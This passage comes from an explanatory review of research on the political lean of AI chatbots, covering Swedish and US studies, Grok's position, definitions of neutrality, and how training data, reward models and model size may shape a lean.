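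Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-step scale, which the researchers converted to scores from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to -2 (only arguments against). They averaged the scores for the neutral prompts and compared them with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, which led the study, presented this as evidence that the models favour no party.

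The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the design pushes every model towards the middle. In the paper's example, the "neutral" prompt is to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already calls for arguments in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. The five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on average) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). The proposals came from both left and right, so a model that argues for most of them will end up near the centre.

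The distance measure has a similar problem. It codes the parties' positions as -2, -1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party took the fewest strong positions. All the distances in the study were between 1.45 and 1.92, so they are weak evidence of which party a model resembles.

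Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six received the same prompts. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, far more than any other model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided in the Post's test. The two tests differed in language, country, task and exact model, so it is unclear why their results differ.

The models also followed explicit instructions. They argued for a proposal in 83–93% of cases when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it in 97–99% when the prompt called it a bad one. Users can therefore usually get an argument for either side, whatever the model's default lean.

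### How readers judge the replies

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2025), in *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation*, asked Americans, rather than another language model, whether models' replies favoured Democrats or Republicans. According to the summary in *PoliticsBench*, they surveyed over 10,000 people about 24 models and found a significant left lean in nearly all of them.

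Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked instead whether people on opposite sides of an issue would approve of the same reply. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans and took ten Reddit posts on each, ranging from neutral to heavily charged. Five models answered the posts in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided reply for each side and a balanced reply with one paragraph per side. Each of the 7,434 participants rated four replies without knowing where they came from.

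The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). They call a reply neutral if it achieves "maximum equal approval". To qualify, a reply must first be efficient, meaning that no other reply wins more approval from one side without losing some from the other. Among the efficient replies, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides:

*y*\* = the efficient reply *y* that minimises |*s*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) - *s*<sub>2</sub>(*y*)|

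where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two sides' approval scores. The efficiency condition stops a refusal that annoys everyone equally from counting as neutral.

| Reply | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
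| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Liberals approved of four of the five defaults more than conservatives did. Liberals approved of GPT's default replies almost as much as openly liberal ones (0.72 and 0.75). But the gap in approval between the two groups was 0.12 for the default replies and 0.28 for the openly liberal ones, so GPT's defaults were much less partisan than open advocacy. On school vouchers and free-speech protection for hate speech, however, conservatives approved of most of the five defaults more than liberals did.

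Each side's approval of the balanced replies was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of replies that took its side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 0.26 lower, because many objected to including the other side at all. Equal approval would also be a poor test for replies to factual questions, where one side may be wrong. Stray and colleagues therefore chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

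### Grok as the main exception

Grok is usually to the right of the other major chatbots, but it is less clear whether it is right of centre. In a 2025 update to the questionnaire results, Rozado found that leading models still leaned left on four orientation tests, with Grok-3 closer to the centre. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, links Grok's answers to Elon Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views.

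The Swedish texts show where Grok differs most:

| Proposal (scores from -2 to +2) | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | -0.03 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | -0.46 | +0.83 |

Grok was more supportive than the others of the first three proposals and less supportive of the last, so a general tendency to agree can't explain this pattern. Even so, Grok's texts were as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, the main centre-right party.

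*PoliticsBench* puts Grok on the right but gives inconsistent figures. The study took eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and had three judge models score the replies on ten traits. Total scores can range from -100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), and the paper gives Grok's total as -7.81, -17.84 and -22.7 in different places. Applying the published weights to the published trait scores produces -17.84. The paper treats Grok's lean as statistically insignificant based on the -7.81 figure, but a mean of -17.84 with the same spread would be significant.

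Some of that score reflects Grok's manner more than its politics. The benchmark counts "moral certainty" as a conservative trait, and without it Grok's total would be about -10. But the judges scored a deliberately balanced text at +15.5, which is left of zero. Measured from that score, Grok is further right than its total suggests, and Gemini, at +14.18 in the same table, is roughly neutral.

Other tests of Grok differ on the direction of its lean. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while the other three chatbots' favoured the left. But in the Post's test, Grok leaned left more often than not, as did Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets to conservatives.

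One possible reason for the disagreement is that Grok's replies in real conversations leaned in both directions, conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice and economics. About a third of its conservative replies came from 66 prompts about alternate Nazi histories, where the judges labelled 59.4% of its replies conservative. Such fiction provides little evidence of Grok's position on present-day policy.

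### Which centre?

In July 2025 the White House ordered that AI from government contractors be "ideologically neutral", which gave the definition of neutrality practical consequences. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have built their own tests. Stray and colleagues criticise these for opaque methods and for not using human raters. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*.

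Researchers have used at least three different centres: the median voter, the positions of political parties, and equal approval from both sides. The choice changes the verdict on the same company's models:

| Standard | OpenAI's models | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| American voters (Aldahoul and colleagues) | GPT-4o is left of the average strong Democrat | On the Democratic side, but xAI's models are the most conservative on average |
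| Swedish parties (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Equally close to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party | Equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates |
| Equal approval (Stray and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 pleases liberals more | Almost even, but with lower approval than a balanced reply gets |

Even within one country, the median voter and the midpoint between the parties differ. On the scale used by Aldahoul and colleagues, the average strong Democrat is at 0, the average strong Republican is at 1, and the median voter is at about 0.30. A model at 0.40 would therefore be to the right of the median voter but to the left of the midpoint between the two groups.

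The order of models from liberal to conservative can even reverse when they are compared with politicians instead of voters. When Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on bills from Congress, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative, although it was among the most liberal on the voter survey. Phi 3.5 MoE moved the opposite way. The researchers point out that a bill's description often doesn't reveal which party supports it, so the models' votes scatter between the two. A model can thus look moderate beside members of Congress because it can't tell which party supports a bill.

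Party positions also depend on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Swedish politics is further left overall, so the same answers could look left-wing in the United States and moderate in Sweden.

Equal approval is a different kind of standard because it concerns how a reply treats an issue and doesn't require the model to hold a middle position. Suppose 70% of voters support a policy. A model that endorses it agrees with the median voter, but the other 30% may reasonably call the reply biased. A reply that gives both sides' best arguments may satisfy both groups, but it contains no position to compare with a voter's or a party's.

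## Where the lean comes from and what it changes

Companies in the United States, Europe and China have built chatbots that lean the same way. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

- The text that base models learn from leans left.
- The later training that turns a base model into an assistant adds the lean.
- Newer chatbots copied the lean from ChatGPT by training on its replies.
- The models follow factual consensus, which on some disputed questions is closer to the left's position.

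More than one of these can be true, and the first two are especially hard to separate. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result:

*p*<sub>chatbot</sub>(*y*) = *p*<sub>base</sub>(*y*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*y*)) / *Z*

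Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* to a given prompt, *r*(*y*) is the reply's score, *β* sets how strongly scores count, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give a left-wing or a right-wing reply, and the left-wing one scores higher by 1/*β*. The chatbot will then give the left-wing reply 73% of the time. The result would be the same if the base model already gave the left-wing reply 73% of the time and both replies scored equally. Testing only the finished chatbot can't show whether its lean came from the base model or from the scores.

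### Training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the first explanation by experiment. They first gave the Political Compass Test to 14 models, ranging from BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The word-filling models completed the sentence "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". The other models replied in their own words, and a stance detector classified the replies.

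The models Feng and colleagues tested fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. They were on average 2.97 points from the centre on the social axis but only 0.87 on the economic axis. BERT and its relatives were more authoritarian than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because early models learned largely from books and later ones from web pages, which tend to be more liberal. A tendency to agree with statements could also explain the difference, since agreeing is usually the authoritarian answer on the compass's social statements.

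The filtering that AI Snake Oil questioned also makes ChatGPT's position doubtful. When Feng and colleagues checked 110 replies by hand, 30 had no clear stance. To remove such replies, they discarded any that the stance detector classified with less than 0.9 confidence. If ChatGPT mostly declined to give an opinion, its score describes only the few replies that remained. The problem is unlikely to affect most of the other models, which were not trained to follow instructions.

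For the main experiment, the researchers collected six sets of text, one each of left-wing, centrist and right-wing writing from news sites and from Reddit. The "centrist" Reddit set came from forums that were not about politics. The researchers removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, then trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each set and repeated the compass test. The left-wing Reddit set had about 800,000 posts, or roughly 35 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

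Training on left-wing text generally moved the models towards the left or libertarian side, and right-wing text moved them the other way. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to -3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit text, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. News changed its economic score more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Training on more text, or going over it more times, did not push the scores to the extremes.

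The researchers also split the text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Training on the later text usually left the model further from the centre than training on the earlier text, which fits the growing polarisation of American politics.

The versions of each model differed only in their extra text, so the experiment is good evidence that political text can change a model's answers. The six-point shift is weaker evidence of a change in politics. A model that always picks the option at one end of the list lands 4.36 points from the social centre, so RoBERTa could have moved a long way by switching from "agree" to "disagree". The study tested robustness by rewording the prompts and statements, which would not reveal such a switch.

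RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, is also very different from a modern chatbot because it fills in blanks instead of holding conversations and had no training as an assistant. The experiment shows that partisan text can produce a lean, but it doesn't show that such text caused ChatGPT's lean.

### Before and after training as an assistant

A more direct approach is to compare base models with finished assistants. Rozado gave the 11 tests from the 24-model survey to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored near the centre, but this doesn't rule out the training text as the source of the lean. Their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a "fake model" that picked answers at random, and the stance detector agreed with Rozado's own reading of their replies only 56% of the time. A base model could have absorbed a left lean from its training text that shows up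 only once fine-tuning has taught it to answer questions coherently, even if the fine-tuning itself is politically neutral.

In a second experiment, Rozado fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5 on political material. "LeftWingGPT" was trained on 7.6 million tokens, including articles from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and excerpts from writers such as Joseph Stiglitz. "RightWingGPT" was trained on 6.8 million tokens, including text from *National Review* and Thomas Sowell. Both sets also contained answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 had written from the matching political side. On the orientation tests, LeftWingGPT moved left and RightWingGPT moved right, as intended.

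Rozado shifted a chatbot's measured political lean with a modest amount of fine-tuning, but chose the training material for its politics and included answers to questions much like those in the tests. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when a company trains a model to be helpful and polite.

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and assistant versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 12 scales of political attitudes. It reports that the assistant was 11% more liberal on average. Most of that difference comes from one scale, about sexism, where the versions differed by 95% of the possible range. Without that scale, the average difference falls to about 3%. The assistant was more liberal on seven scales, more conservative on four and the same on one.

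The base model also gave answers that make little political sense. It got the most liberal score possible on one general ideology scale but 68 out of 72 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. On the sexism scale, it strongly agreed with every statement. It seems to have repeated one option, so the comparison may measure how well each version understood the task.

Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots how much fine-tuning had contributed to their lean, and the estimates averaged 11% too. The match is very weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, models have no record of how each stage of training affected them.

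In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) got more stable results from base models by putting real survey respondents' answers in the prompt as examples. With this method, they found that training a model to follow instructions can change the direction of its bias, so this training does more than reveal an existing lean.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) studied a related bias, favouritism towards particular countries, by comparing base and finished models from seven laboratories. In six of the seven, the later training shifted answers towards the developer's own country or region, and the base models were often much more neutral. But Barmettler's Swiss test found no detectable difference in left-right lean by country of origin, so local preferences at each company are a poor explanation for the lean their models share.

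### The politics of the training data

Most companies don't publish their training data, but a few open projects do. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They then had a further model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. For each policy, the dataset's stance was

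stance = (supporting - opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so 70 documents in favour and 30 against would give +0.4. They compared these stances with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting advice applications.

| Dataset and model | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, base training) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
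| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, late base training) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, base training) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia, base training) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example replies (OLMo 3, fine-tuning) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred and rejected replies (OLMo 3, fine-tuning) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The labelling probably understates the gap, because in a test on news articles it identified 59% of the left-leaning ones but 75% of the right-leaning ones. The researchers also did a separate count based on the known politics of news outlets in the three datasets where this was possible, and again found more left-leaning material in each.

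The fine-tuning data contained less political content than the base training data but was more one-sided. On the eight policies, the OLMo 3 base model's answers already fell on the same side as the finished assistant's, though less strongly, so for this model at least, the lean seems to have begun in base training and grown afterwards. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using 72 combinations of wording and instructions, so they could detect a weak lean that might have looked like noise in Rozado's ten runs.

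The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the eight policies are left-wing and others right-wing, so any two left-leaning sources will tend to support and oppose the same ones. The base-training datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. Each correlation also covers only eight policies, and the one for Pythia was not statistically significant.

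Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with a narrower test in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases and compared the answers with documents on the same issues in five large text collections. The answers of two assistant versions of an earlier OLMo correlated with Dolma, their actual training data, at 0.57 and 0.63. These answers matched the data significantly better than they matched the opinions of surveyed Americans, and the researchers found no significant link with fine-tuning data. But the answers of six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, including models whose makers have not disclosed their training data. The results are therefore better evidence for an influence from web text in general than for any one dataset as the cause.

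### Reward models and factual consensus

Reward models are a likely route for a lean to enter during later training, but they are not independent of the training text, because developers usually build them from existing language models. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model keeps some of the values of the model it was built from. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences, and the researchers traced the difference to the base models. These are broad values, not party positions, but a political lean could pass through in the same way.

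Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, measured the political lean of reward models directly. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, then compared the scores that reward models gave them. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

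The researchers then tested whether a preference for truth could produce the same result. They trained base models of three sizes from the Pythia family as reward models on four sets of true and false statements, such as science questions and everyday facts. They removed the few examples with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

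At first sight this supports the idea that left-wing answers are simply more often factually correct. The results by topic count against it. Adding each topic's effect to the overall effect shows how much higher the truth-trained models scored right-wing statements than left-wing ones:

| Topic | Right-wing minus left-wing score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | -0.23 |
| Climate change | -0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
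| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The models had a much stronger left preference on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, than on climate change. If factual consensus caused the lean, climate change should be among the topics with the strongest left preference. The three public reward models did favour the left most on climate change, but their preference on animal rights was almost as strong.

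Factors other than truth may also have influenced the scores. Word patterns that happened to mark both false and right-wing statements could explain the result for only one of the four sets. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for the left than for the right.

Factual consensus may still explain answers associated with the left on questions such as whether humans are warming the climate, but it can't explain a lean on whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt or how much tax the rich should pay. Stray and colleagues left factual questions out of their survey, and liberals still approved of replies from most chatbots more than conservatives did.

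Neuman and colleagues argue that a left lean need not be a "bias." They reserve that word for prejudice or distortion, and see the models' emphasis on care and fairness as a legitimate difference in moral priorities. Their argument concerns how to judge the lean and doesn't explain its cause.

### Copying from ChatGPT

Developers often fine-tune new models on replies written by older ones, because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Rozado suggested that ChatGPT's lean could have spread this way, but thought it would be surprising if ChatGPT's replies had determined the politics of all 24 models.

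Copying also can't explain where the first lean came from. The Pile, which has more than two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and three of the four datasets that Fulay and colleagues used to turn it into a reward model were also made without ChatGPT. Nearly all the resulting models still leaned left.

Training a model on other models' output does not always strengthen a lean. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained small base models on social media posts written by earlier models in a chain, and the share of politically neutral posts rose. Such training may help explain why chatbots from different companies resemble one another so closely, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

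### Does size matter?

If models absorb their politics from text, larger ones might absorb more. *Large Means Left* converted each model's agreement with the German parties into seats in an imaginary Bundestag and calculated how far left of the middle the average seat was. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and the largest 22%. The study covered only a few models, and its scale puts the Greens exactly in the middle, so a model that agreed only with them would count as neutral.

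Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tested 43 models on American survey questions and found that size did not significantly predict their lean. They could check this only for the open models, which ranged from 2 to 176 billion parameters. Their score also gives less weight to inconsistent answers:

score = (*D* - *R*) × (1 - *H* / log<sub>2</sub> 3)

where *D* and *R* are the shares of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican answers and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how mixed the answers are. A model that answers 80% for Democrats and 20% for Republicans scores 0.33, while one that always sides with Democrats scores 1. If larger models simply answered more consistently, this score should have made them look further left.

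Peng and colleagues compared models from many companies, whereas *Large Means Left* included small and large versions of the same Llama models. The models in Peng's comparison differed in many aspects of training besides size, and the study sorted them into only three political groups, so a moderate effect of size would be easy to miss. Debevc and colleagues also found a stronger lean in larger models within two families, though the larger models' more consistent answers could account for much of the difference. Haller and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models generally showed less bias when the prompt included survey answers. Size may strengthen a lean within a family, but it poorly predicts which of two companies' models leans further left.

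### Effects on hate-speech and misinformation detectors

A political lean could matter even in a program that never expresses an opinion. Feng and colleagues took RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left-wing or right-wing text, and trained all five on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table gives their overall F1 scores, which combine how many of the target texts a detector finds with how many of the texts it flags are targets. The last three columns show performance on hate speech aimed at particular groups.

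| RoBERTa's extra training | Hate speech (F1) | Misinformation (F1) | Against Black people | Against white people | Against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.15 | 88.37 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Left-wing news | 81.44 | 88.15 | 89.93 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 81.77 | 87.25 | 89.84 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-wing news | 80.66 | 85.69 | 88.81 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
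| Right-wing Reddit | 80.19 | 85.05 | 88.03 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

Overall hate-speech detection barely changed, with 1.6 points between the best and worst versions. Misinformation detection varied more, by 3.1 points among the partisan versions, none of which beat the original RoBERTa.

Feng and colleagues emphasise the differences between target groups. The left-wing versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black people and the right-wing ones at detecting it against white people, but both gaps were under two points. The pattern did not hold for hate speech against men, where right-wing news produced the best detector and right-wing Reddit the worst.

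They report that left-wing versions were stricter about misinformation from right-wing outlets and more lenient about misinformation from left-wing ones, and that right-wing versions did the reverse. The version trained on left-wing news scored 93.10% on items from Fox News and 87.57% on items from CNN. Some of the outlet scores depend on very few items. That version's 96.30% for *National Review* fits 26 correct answers out of 27, in which case one item is worth almost four points.

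Gaps this small could still matter on a platform that checks millions of posts a day. But they come from deliberately partisan training, so they don't show how much harm the milder lean of an ordinary model would do.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues combined the partisan models into an "ensemble", which bases its decisions on all their predictions. Its F1 score was 83.57 for hate speech, against 81.77 for the best single partisan model, and 90.50 for misinformation, against 88.15. They credit the range of political perspectives, but they compared the ensemble only with single models. Combining several classifiers often improves accuracy whatever their politics, because their individual errors partly cancel out, so the gain could have come from that instead. A comparison with an ensemble of equally many non-partisan models would have separated the two explanations.
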